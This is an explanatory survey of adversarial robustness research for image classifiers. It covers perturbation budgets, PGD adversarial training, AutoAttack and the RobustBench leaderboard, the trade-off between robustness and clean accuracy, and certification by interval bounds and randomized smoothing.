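Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% result is lower but more informative, because a network that learned from the visible content of those pictures would call dogs frogs on the real test set and get nearly everything wrong. The useful information must have come from the alterations. With random labels, the network could have learned something useful from the visible content, and Ilyas and colleagues cite a follow-up analysis by Goh that found a small effect of this kind.

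They also tried the reverse, using a network already trained to resist attacks to build a CIFAR-10 training set that kept mainly the features this network relied on. Ordinary training on this set produced 48% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, compared with 4% on the original pictures. Clean accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. The training method was the same, so the vulnerability depends partly on the data.

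The experiment shows that some adversarial changes carry information about the class, but not that all do. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this and cite adversarial examples built by Nakkiran from which a new network can't learn to classify normal pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights.

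Researchers also disagree about what non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them may be small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful they are, arguing that a network should be able to learn good general representations from them if they are as useful as natural features.

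The two explanations are largely compatible. Linearity explains how faint signals add up to a large change in the score, and non-robust features explain why a network relies on those signals. Ilyas and colleagues still consider local linearity an insufficient explanation, partly because less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. In their account, ordinary training does not favor a dog's ears over an equally predictive faint pattern. People do, and researchers impose that preference when they decide which changes should not affect the answer.

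### Why researchers kept the limit

To count a classifier's errors on altered pictures, a researcher needs to know the correct label for each one. If the attacker could change anything, a person would have to check whether each altered picture of a cat still showed a cat. If a limit keeps the changes small enough, the researcher can assume that the original label still applies, and a program can count the errors. Goodfellow and colleagues described the same idea in training on adversarial examples, where a rule that copies labels from nearby points replaces the human labeller. Gilmer and colleagues call this label propagation.

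The limit ε is therefore the largest change to a picture at which a researcher still trusts the original label. In spam filtering, the limit had a different purpose: it reflected how changing an advertisement made it less useful to the spammer.

Goodfellow and colleagues chose ℓ∞ because a classifier should not change its output when every pixel value changes by less than the camera or file can record. An 8-bit image, for example, discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range. Tanay and Griffin considered the norm reasonable but arbitrary, because how visible a change is also depends on how many pixels it affects.

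None of this described a real attacker. Gilmer and colleagues, with Goodfellow among them, later wrote that the norm ball in the 2014 paper was intended as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate and whose solution might carry over to other problems. By 2018, the most successful defences trained models directly against changes within the ball, but the resulting robustness did not seem to extend to other kinds of attack.

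The easy evaluation was still valuable because it let different groups test their methods under the same rule. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe robustness within the ball as necessary but not sufficient for general robustness. A classifier that fails on invisible changes is clearly not robust, but one that withstands them may still fail on a cropped or rotated picture. They also say this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved.

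### Where the customary values came from

The standard ℓ∞ limits are 0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. None of them appears to be based on an experiment on human vision or on a real attack.

The MNIST limit has the clearest rationale. Nearly every pixel in these digits is close to 0 (no ink) or 1 (ink). Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should therefore tolerate ε = 0.25, and noted that people could easily read the altered digits. At that limit, blank pixels stay at or below 0.25 and inked pixels stay at or above 0.75. Mądry and colleagues used 0.3, which still leaves a gap between the two. At 0.5 the gap disappears, and an attacker could turn every digit into the same grey square.

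In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) tried to retrain the Madry defence with perturbation budgets from 0.1 to 1.0, but failed above 0.3. They found this understandable because such large distortions are clearly visible. Visibility can't be the whole reason, since ink and blank paper can still be told apart at 0.4.

For CIFAR-10, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.1 on rescaled images, so their value is not directly comparable with later ones. Mądry and colleagues used a limit of 8/255. They wanted the permitted changes to reflect perceptual similarity, took the ℓ∞ ball as a natural choice, and called for better measures of similarity. Their reasoning supports a small ball but gives no reason to choose 8 over 6 or 10. The earlier argument about the precision of image files doesn't either, because it covers only changes of less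 than one level.

On ImageNet, the perturbation in the panda example changed each pixel value by only about one level out of 255. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) reported that the usual limit had grown to 16/255 and showed that changes of this size could alter what a person sees. In a photograph of a bobsled, the attack erased the curb beside the track and added faint images to the white background. Changes that large may not leave the picture's content intact. The origin of the later limit, 4/255, is unclear.

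Researchers compared perturbation budgets with what people can see, mostly by inspecting examples themselves. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) judged that sign perturbations become visible at about 15, apparently in brightness levels. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) described changes to CIFAR-10 images as barely detectable at 16 levels and the class as unrecognisable beyond 30. But in a survey on whether people could spot altered pictures, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) first showed participants an example of a "highly perturbed" image with a budget of 8/255, or 8 levels.

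That budget was still used in 2026 for attacks on models that take both pictures and text. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) measured its effect with LPIPS, a score that uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look. The altered pictures scored 0.067 on average, compared with 0.006 for resaving the picture as a high-quality JPEG and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. Some of the changes were visible on close inspection, and the paper does not claim that they are imperceptible.

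## CIFAR-10 at 8/255: training and measuring robustness

Goodfellow and colleagues' sign method raises the loss in a single step. Mądry and colleagues found that a network trained on single-step examples with larger budgets can learn to resist that step and still fail on other changes of the same size. They instead trained against a stronger, multi-step attack, and their method is still the basis of the most robust image classifiers. Researchers usually compare these classifiers on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which lets each colour value change by up to eight levels.

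### Training on the worst permitted change

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small on unaltered pictures. Mądry and colleagues proposed making the loss small on the worst permitted version of each picture:

minimise over θ: E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with the maximum over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

In the standard game, the attacker tries to solve the inner maximization problem and the designer tries to solve the outer minimization problem. If the designer could bring this quantity close to zero, almost no permitted change would fool the network, whatever method the attacker used.

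Mądry and colleagues approximated the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD). It resembles Biggio and colleagues' attack on PDF detectors but uses the sign of the gradient. For CIFAR-10 it works as follows:

1. **Random start.** Add a random amount between −8 and +8 levels to each colour value of the original picture.
2. **Signed step.** Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture, and move each value by two levels in the direction that raises the loss.
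3. **Projection.** If a value is now more than eight levels from the original, move it back to exactly eight.
4. **Clipping.** If a value is below 0 or above 255, move it back into the legal range.
5. **Repeat.** Return to the signed step until the set number of steps is complete.

As a formula, each round computes

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ)),

where gₜ is the gradient at the current picture, α is the step size, and Π stands for the projection and clipping. Suppose a value starts at 100 and the random start moves it to 105. Two upward steps would take it to 107 and then 109, but the projection returns it to 108. For a value that starts at 3, the budget would allow anything from −5 to 11, and clipping narrows this to between 0 and 11.

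PGD could miss the worst change because the loss has many separate peaks inside the ball. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several test pictures. The peaks it found were far apart but very similar in height. Mądry's team conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher peaks, though they could not rule out a few isolated ones.

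Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. For each batch of pictures, the program runs PGD against the current network, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered pictures, which keep their original labels. Each adjustment changes the network slightly, so the program has to compute new attacks for the next batch.

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute. Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps on CIFAR-10, and each step needs an extra forward and backward pass through the network. Later work commonly uses ten. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training iteration with ten steps takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

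The network also has to be large. Small networks trained against PGD gave every picture the same label. A network ten times wider than the standard one reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. Its accuracy under the single-step sign method was 56.1%, so testing with that attack alone would have overstated its robustness by about ten points. Mądry and colleagues called the result significant but "still far from satisfactory".

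### AutoAttack

Other groups soon claimed higher robust accuracy, but each chose its own attacks and settings, and many of the defences later failed against stronger attacks. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) observed that even researchers who tried to follow published guidelines could get the evaluation wrong. Croce and Hein attributed this to the lack of a test that worked without tuning for each new defence, so they built AutoAttack.

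Part of the problem was PGD's fixed step size, because the loss tends to level off after a few steps at a value that depends heavily on that size. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε, the full width of the ball, and runs checks at set iterations. It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if neither the best loss nor the step size has changed since then. After halving, it continues from the best image found so far.

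PGD can also fail because of the usual loss function, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. When that probability is extremely close to 1, the computer rounds it to exactly 1 and the gradient becomes zero. For example, if a network's three highest scores are 10, 6 and 2, and the correct class has the score of 10, its probability is about 98%. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change the network's predictions, but the probability then rounds to 1 and PGD has no gradient to follow.

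Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference of logits ratio, where "logits" are the raw class scores:

DLR = −(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃).

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, z_other is the highest score among the other classes, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. In the example this is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5, with or without the factor of 100. It becomes positive once a wrong class has the highest score.

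AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence:

- **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy** looks for any wrong answer.
- **Auto-PGD with a targeted form of DLR** tries to reach nine wrong classes one by one, which on CIFAR-10 is all of them.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that produces a given wrong class, again trying nine.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It makes random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries.

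The three gradient-based attacks take 100 steps per run. An image counts as correctly classified under attack only if all four attacks fail on it. Using different attacks matters because each can fail badly on its own. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 89.48% accuracy against one CIFAR-10 defence, while the targeted DLR version left 0%. FAB found no errors against another defence, but Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 20.44%.

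Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 models from recent papers, not counting defences that use randomness. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one model, and the difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network fell comparatively little, to 44.04%. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

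### RobustBench

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues set up a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack in *RobustBench* (2020). The leaderboard's CIFAR-10 ranking at 8/255 is the one researchers report most often, according to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021).

A fixed set of attacks can give a wrong answer for a defence that happens to disable them. RobustBench therefore accepts only classifiers that meet three conditions:

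- **Their gradients are generally not zero.** Without gradients, most of AutoAttack has nothing to follow.
- **They give the same output every time for the same input.** Randomness makes gradient estimates noisy, and a picture may be right on one run and wrong on the next.
- **They do not run an optimisation loop while classifying.** Such a loop makes gradients very expensive or difficult to compute.

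Croce and colleagues argue that the defences these rules exclude often make attacks harder to run without making the classifier much more robust. They acknowledge that the rules may bias the leaderboard and plan to relax them if reliable standard tests appear.

Entrants to the leaderboard must have a public paper and normally share the trained model, which the organisers test themselves. AutoAttack issues a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the gradient-based attacks reached. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it should not do much better than attacks that do, and a large difference suggests that the gradients are misleading. One model triggered the warning with a robust accuracy of 18.5%, and restarting Square Attack 30 times lowered that to 7.4%. The leaderboard therefore has a separate column for the lowest accuracy that any known attack has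 achieved.

Every number in these columns is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. A proof of robustness would give a lower bound, but Croce and colleagues leave proofs out because those bounds are often far too low.

### The record since 2018

The table lists some of the models that raised the record, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack.

| Year | Main change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
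|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | PGD training with a wide network | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | Additional training pictures | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | Larger network, additional pictures | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | Better data augmentation | 92.2% | 66.6% |
| 2024 | Better balance of network size and data | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| 2024 | Filter added after training | 93.6% | 75.3% |

In 2023, two other groups raised the record, the first to 70.69% with better synthetic training images and the second to 71.07% with a modified network design. The 73.7% model is from Bartoldson and colleagues.

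The highest figure, 75.28%, comes from Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*. They added a filter before each activation function of an already trained network. The filter replaces any internal value close to its average with the average itself. Small variations around the average carry little information about the picture, but an attacker can exploit them. Removing them barely lowers clean accuracy.

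The gain may not be real. The filter has a gradient of zero wherever it blocks variation, which is why Amini and colleagues add it after training. The zero gradient also removes part of the signal that AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks use, so an adaptive attack that ignored the filter when computing gradients might find more errors. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' model first on the leaderboard, possibly because Amini and colleagues' model leads under AutoAttack but not under the strongest known attack.

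Either way, progress on the leaderboard seems to have stopped. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, notes that its newest model dates from 2024.

### The price in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually compare them with earlier robust models, so a reader can't tell how much the training lowered clean accuracy. Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of every model on RobustBench with that of ordinary classifiers. The 98 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 average 87.49% clean accuracy, 12 points below the best ordinary model's 99.50%.

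Part of that gap comes from the choice of network, because robust models tend to use older designs. Bunzel therefore also compared each robust model with an ordinary model of the same architecture. Many of those architectures have no published accuracy for an ordinary model, so he used the accuracy of a related architecture instead. The last column of the table excludes these substitutes.

| Benchmark | Robust models | Mean gap to best ordinary model | Mean gap to matched architecture | Exact matches only |
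|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 points | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of pictures as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. Its much larger gaps suggest that robustness requires giving up more accuracy when the classes are harder to tell apart.

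In Mądry and colleagues' experiment, the same wide network reached 95.2% accuracy on unperturbed images with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The loss of 7.9 points equals the average over exact matches.

The best recent robust models lose less ordinary accuracy. Amini and colleagues' model, at 93.6%, is 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier. No one has published the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network with the same architecture, but Bunzel uses a substitute with 95.34% accuracy for a similar network. Compared with that substitute, the gap would be only about 1.7 points. This probably understates the loss, because the robust network, unlike the substitute, was trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images.

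### Is the trade-off inherent?

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that in a simple setting, better training cannot avoid the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. They argue that robust and ordinary classifiers learn fundamentally different features.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a picture's overall shape gives the right class 90% of the time, and no permitted change can alter the shape. A thousand faint patterns together give the right class almost every time, but an attacker can reverse them all within the budget. A classifier that relies on the patterns has nearly 100% clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy. One that uses only the shape scores 90% on both. More training data would not help the shape classifier, because the shape doesn't contain the information needed to classify the other 10%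 of pictures.

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found a related pattern in 18 ordinary ImageNet classifiers, where attackers needed smaller changes to fool the more accurate ones. On its fitted curve, the ℓ∞ size of the change falls by about two-thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. The suggested reason is that telling similar dog breeds apart requires a classifier to respond to small differences, which an attacker can imitate. However, none of this shows what a network trained for both accuracy and robustness could achieve.

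The proof applies to real photographs only if, like the invented example, they contain information that exists solely in features an attacker can reverse. If the robust features are enough to identify the object, the loss of accuracy comes from limited data, limited networks or imperfect training, and better methods should reduce it. Croce and colleagues found that additional data eases the trade-off, and clean and robust accuracy have both risen a long way since 2018, so at least part of the early loss was avoidable. But for 96 of the 98 models, Bunzel found the accuracy of an ordinarily trained model with the same or a related architecture, and none of the 96 matches it, so the evidence doesn't show that the loss can be eliminated.

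### A predicted ceiling, and a test on people

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether larger networks and more data would eventually solve the CIFAR-10 problem. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality. They then fitted a formula of a kind that researchers also use for language models:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

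N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and L is a loss that combines performance on clean and attacked pictures. The terms with N and D shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. In the full version, B and E also depend on the quality of the synthetic pictures.

According to the formula, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A 79-million-parameter network trained with the same amount of computation beat it by about one point. Further scaling on these principles led to the 73.71% model.

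The long-range prediction was that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic data. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. The 73.71% model needed a little over 10²¹ operations. These predictions extrapolate across many orders of magnitude, so they are much less certain than the comparisons between trained models.

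To find out why the formula predicts a limit, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures that their best model misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to label the altered versions. The three people then labelled the originals, and their average accuracy was 25 points higher on those.

Assuming people would have labelled the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. The agreement may be partly coincidence, since the ceiling is an extrapolation and the human accuracy comes from three people who knew the purpose of the study.

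Bartoldson and colleagues accepted a picture as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. They judged 727 of the 2,629 pictures invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong label. A horse, for example, could now look like another animal. Most of the other invalid pictures no longer showed any clear object. Without the invalid pictures, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

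This undermines the original reason for the limit, which was that a small enough change doesn't alter the correct label. At 8/255 that assumption failed for about 7% of the test set, and a network that classifies those images as people do is marked wrong. The failure depends on the network under attack as well as the size of the limit. Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that changes designed to fool robust networks fool people more often than changes designed to fool ordinary ones. An attack on an ordinary network can use faint patterns that people don't notice, but a robust network is mostly unaffected by those, so the attack has to alter something visible. The benchmark therefore becomes less reliable as the models tested on it improve.

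### What 75% tells an operator

A robust accuracy of 75.28% means that the model correctly classified 7,528 of 10,000 test pictures under AutoAttack. It misclassified about 640 of the others without any attack, so the attack caused roughly 1,830 errors. Such numbers can help an operator choose between two training methods, because both are evaluated with the same test.

The figure applies to attacks on a deployed system only if the attacker has to use one picture drawn at random, in which case three out of four attacks would fail. With ten random pictures to choose from, an attacker would have about a 94% chance that AutoAttack works on at least one. An attacker who has the model's parameters could also find out which one before submitting anything.

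Attackers without the parameters may do much worse. When Mądry and colleagues computed attacks on a separately trained copy of their network, the original kept 64.2% accuracy. With attacks computed on a version with ordinary training, it kept 86.0%, just below its 87.3% accuracy on clean images. AutoAttack's figure therefore probably understates accuracy against attackers like these.

Accuracy at 8/255 overstates robustness against attackers who can make larger changes. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares small CIFAR-10 networks trained with PGD for different budgets. When each network is tested at its training budget, accuracy under AutoAttack is 46.95% at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255, which is close to guessing. A network trained only for 8/255 would probably do even worse against the larger changes.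 The test also excludes other kinds of change, such as stickers, and Croce and colleagues warn that a good result on RobustBench does not guarantee safety in real use.

Croce and colleagues found that the average also hides wide differences in robust accuracy between classes, with especially poor results for deer. They found most of the robust models underconfident. The average difference between confidence and accuracy was 21 points, compared with 4 for an ordinary model. Rescaling the confidence values removes much, but not all, of this error. An operator who sends low-confidence pictures to a human reviewer would need to rescale the values first, or the reviewer would receive many pictures that the model had classified correctly.

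## Handwritten digits: what a proof of robustness covers

When AutoAttack finds no change that fools a classifier, a better search might still find one. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) ran PGD on a picture of an eight from MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits. With 200 steps and ten random restarts, PGD found no change within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 that fooled the network. An exhaustive search then found one that made the network classify the picture as a two.

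A certificate removes this doubt by proving that the model gives the same answer for every input within a given radius of the starting point. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model classifies correctly and for which such a proof exists. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy. MNIST suits a study of these proofs because in 2020 it was still the only vision task on which networks could withstand large changes to the input, according to *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020).

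### Interval bounds

Exact verifiers determine whether any allowed change to a picture can alter its classification, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, report that none had scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 units. Conservative methods need less computation and never certify an unsafe picture, but they may fail to certify a safe one. Interval bound propagation, one of the simplest, replaces each pixel value and activation with a range.

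Suppose a unit computes y = 2a − b from two pixel values, a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, so y = 0.8. With ε = 0.1, a can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and b from 0.1 to 0.3. The smallest y combines the smallest a with the largest b, which gives 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5. The largest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. Both bounds are positive, so no permitted change can make y negative. With ε = 0.3, the range is [−0.1, 1.7], which includes zero, so the bounds no longer prove that y stays positive.

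For a whole layer, the program tracks the centre μ and the half-width r of each range:

new μ = Wμ + c, new r = |W| r.

W holds the layer's weights, |W| their absolute values, and c the layer's constants. For the single unit, the half-width is (2 + 1)ε = 3ε, so the sign is certain if ε is below 0.8/3, or about 0.27. Most networks then replace negative values with zero. This function never decreases, so the program can apply it to both ends of the range, and [−0.1, 1.7] becomes [0, 1.7]. After the last layer, the program certifies the picture if the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

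The ranges can be wider than necessary because each unit's range is computed separately, even though different units depend on the same pixels. Suppose the correct class has score z = 2a + b and the only other class has score y = 2a − b. With ε = 0.1, z lies in [0.9, 1.5] and y lies in [0.5, 1.1]. These ranges overlap, so comparing them doesn't prove that the correct class wins. But it always does, because z − y = 2b, which lies between 0.2 and 0.6. Gowal and colleagues avoid this problem in the last layer by computing the range of the difference directly. In earlier layers, the ranges can still be too wide, and the excess can build up.

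They reduced it through training. Their loss function combines the ordinary loss with a second one, computed as if the correct class had its lowest possible score and all the others their highest. Training starts with ε at zero and the ordinary loss alone, then gradually raises ε and the weight of the second loss. The resulting weights make the simple ranges nearly exact. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 for ordinary training and 8.5 for adversarial training.

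| Data and ℓ∞ radius | Certified by intervals alone | Certified with a slower solver |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.1% | 97.8% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 85.0% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 44.1% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 31.6% | 32.0% |

Gowal and colleagues gave the solver ten minutes per picture to find an exact answer, then used a conservative method if it hadn't found one. They counted every unresolved picture as a failure. The best earlier certified accuracy on MNIST at a perturbation size of 0.3 was 80.7%. At 0.1, PGD caused errors on 2.11% of the digits and the proofs left 2.23% uncertified, so the robust accuracy is known to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

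Robustness is much harder to prove for natural pictures. The certified 32.0% on CIFAR-10 is lower than the 44.0% that Mądry and colleagues' network scored under AutoAttack, though a stronger attack could still reduce the 44.0%. On ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, with a radius of only 1/255, Gowal and colleagues certified 6.1%. That network's clean accuracy was 16%, compared with 51% for an ordinary network.

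### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues' method needs no access to the network's layers. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in the picture, asks the network for a label, and repeats this many times with new noise. The most frequent label is the answer of the "smoothed" classifier. If the network gives that label with probability p, no change with an ℓ2 size below

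R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed answer. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹(p), is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a normal variable falls with probability p.

To see why, imagine the noisy copies as a cloud around the picture. An attacker who changes the picture by δ moves the whole cloud by δ, and some copies may cross into a region where the network answers differently. Cohen and colleagues prove that the worst case is a network whose boundary is flat and at right angles to δ. Even then, the probability of the original label is still

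Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than R. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33. A change of size 0.5 leaves the label with a probability of at least 91%, and a change of size 1.0 leaves at least 63%. The guarantee ends at R, about 1.16. Cohen and colleagues show that no larger radius is provable from these probabilities alone.

This is an ℓ2 guarantee, and it becomes weak when converted to ℓ∞. If each of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 values changes by t, the ℓ2 size of the change is t√3,072. This is below 1.16 only if t is below about 0.021, or 5.3/255, which is well below the usual 8/255. For a 224 × 224 colour picture, the same radius covers a change of less than one brightness level per value. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger pictures can tolerate more noise before their content disappears, so σ can be larger.

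An operator can compute R for a picture the deployed classifier receives without knowing its true label or whether someone has altered it. If an attacker changed the original by less than R, the original lies inside the ball around the altered picture, so the classifier would have given the original the same answer, though that answer may be wrong.

### What a certificate costs

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it from samples and uses a lower confidence bound. Suppose the operator accepts a 0.1% risk of a false certificate. If all 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, the bound on p is 0.9931, and with σ = 0.5 the radius cannot exceed 1.23. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius can reach 1.91. Large radii therefore need many samples, even for the easiest pictures.

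They also need more noise, which lowers clean accuracy. Cohen and colleagues' 2019 results on ImageNet were the first tight certificates of this kind at full resolution:

| ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

A radius of 1.0 allows one colour value to change from black to full brightness, or 1,000 values to change by eight levels each. The 49% and 37% certificates do not cover a one-level change to every value of a 224 × 224 picture, which has an ℓ2 size of about 1.5 and is roughly the change that caused the panda to be classified as a gibbon.

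According to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), smoothing was still the leading certification method in 2025 because it works with large networks of any design, though it usually needs tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy samples. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation based on a linear approximation of the network near each picture. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with certification nearly ten times faster.

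Smoothing usually keeps the risk of a false certificate below 0.1%, but *LipNeXt* (2026) considers any such risk unacceptable where security is critical. It instead builds networks with a limit on how fast their output can change as the input changes, known as a Lipschitz bound, so certification requires no sampling. For example, the output of the unit y = 2a − b changes by at most √5, or about 2.24, per unit of ℓ2 distance. If y is 0.8, the input must move at least 0.8/2.24, or about 0.36, before y can reach zero. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues described such bounds as very loose for expressive networks, but *LipNeXt* extends the approach to models with a billion parameters.

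Even a deterministic proof depends on the program that checks it. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites SoundnessBench, a test suite that revealed bugs in three established verifiers.

### Changes outside the ball

A certificate does not apply to an attacker who makes a larger change than it covers. Gilmer and colleagues tested this case on the MNIST model by Mądry and colleagues, which is adversarially trained rather than certified but had withstood many attacks at ε = 0.3. They had in mind an attacker who wants to post intimate pictures of a person and has to get them past an automatic detector. The victim must remain recognisable, but the rest of the picture can look as strange as the attacker likes. In the MNIST test, the digit took the place of the victim.

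Their attack could set background pixels to any value but could not change the digit. They counted a pixel as background if it was more than two steps, horizontal and vertical steps added together, from every pixel brighter than 0.7. The model's accuracy fell to 0%, although the digits were still easy to read.

A second attack drew a straight line at a random angle across the picture. It used no gradients and no knowledge of the model, and it needed a median of six queries to cause an error. Someone with no expertise could do this by hand. A larger ε wouldn't help, because a ball big enough to include the altered pictures would also contain pictures of other digits.

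An attacker can also submit unaltered pictures and wait for a mistake, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. The smoothed ImageNet classifier with certificates at radius 3.0 gets 56% of unaltered pictures wrong, so this attack would usually succeed on the first try. Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, puts less weight on this comparison because he thinks security also depends on whether errors are easy to find and repeat, which an error rate on random test pictures doesn't measure.

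### Several norms at once

A designer could try to cover more attacks by training against several norms. This is adversarial training, except that the worst change may come from any of several balls. The program can run one attack for each norm and train on the result with the highest loss, or on all the results. The balls overlap only partly. On MNIST, changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 has an ℓ2 size of 8.4. Turning a single blank pixel white has an ℓ2 size of only 1, but it falls outside the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3. Training against one kind of change can make a network more vulnerable to another, as Tramèr and colleagues note in their discussion of earlier work.

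Smoothing with other types of noise can certify robustness in other norms. The comparison in the Laplace-bridged paper includes a 2020 method with uniform noise, which certified 69.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 and 29.2% at 3.0. Turning one black pixel white has an ℓ1 size of 3, so the method certified fewer than a third of the pictures against a change of that size. Without noise in training, it certified about 10%, which is no better than guessing.

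Average robustness across attacks can be much better than the worst case. Talluri tested leading CIFAR-10 models with several norms and found a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness. The finding comes from one independent researcher evaluating his own tool, but it agrees with an earlier benchmark he cites, MultiRobustBench. That benchmark tested 16 models with nine attacks at 20 strengths each, and worst-case accuracy was below random guessing. Worst-case results depend heavily on the maximum attack strength, since every model fails if the permitted change is large enough.

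### Distance and what people see

Adding norms also does not help if distance in pixel values is a poor measure of what a picture shows. Gilmer and colleagues give a one-pixel shift as an example of a subtle change with a large norm. If a vertical stroke 20 pixels high in an MNIST image moves one pixel to the right, a reader still sees the same digit, but 20 white pixels turn black along the stroke's left edge and 20 black pixels turn white along its right edge. This change has an ℓ0 size of 40, an ℓ2 size of 6.3 and an ℓ∞ size of 1, the largest possible.

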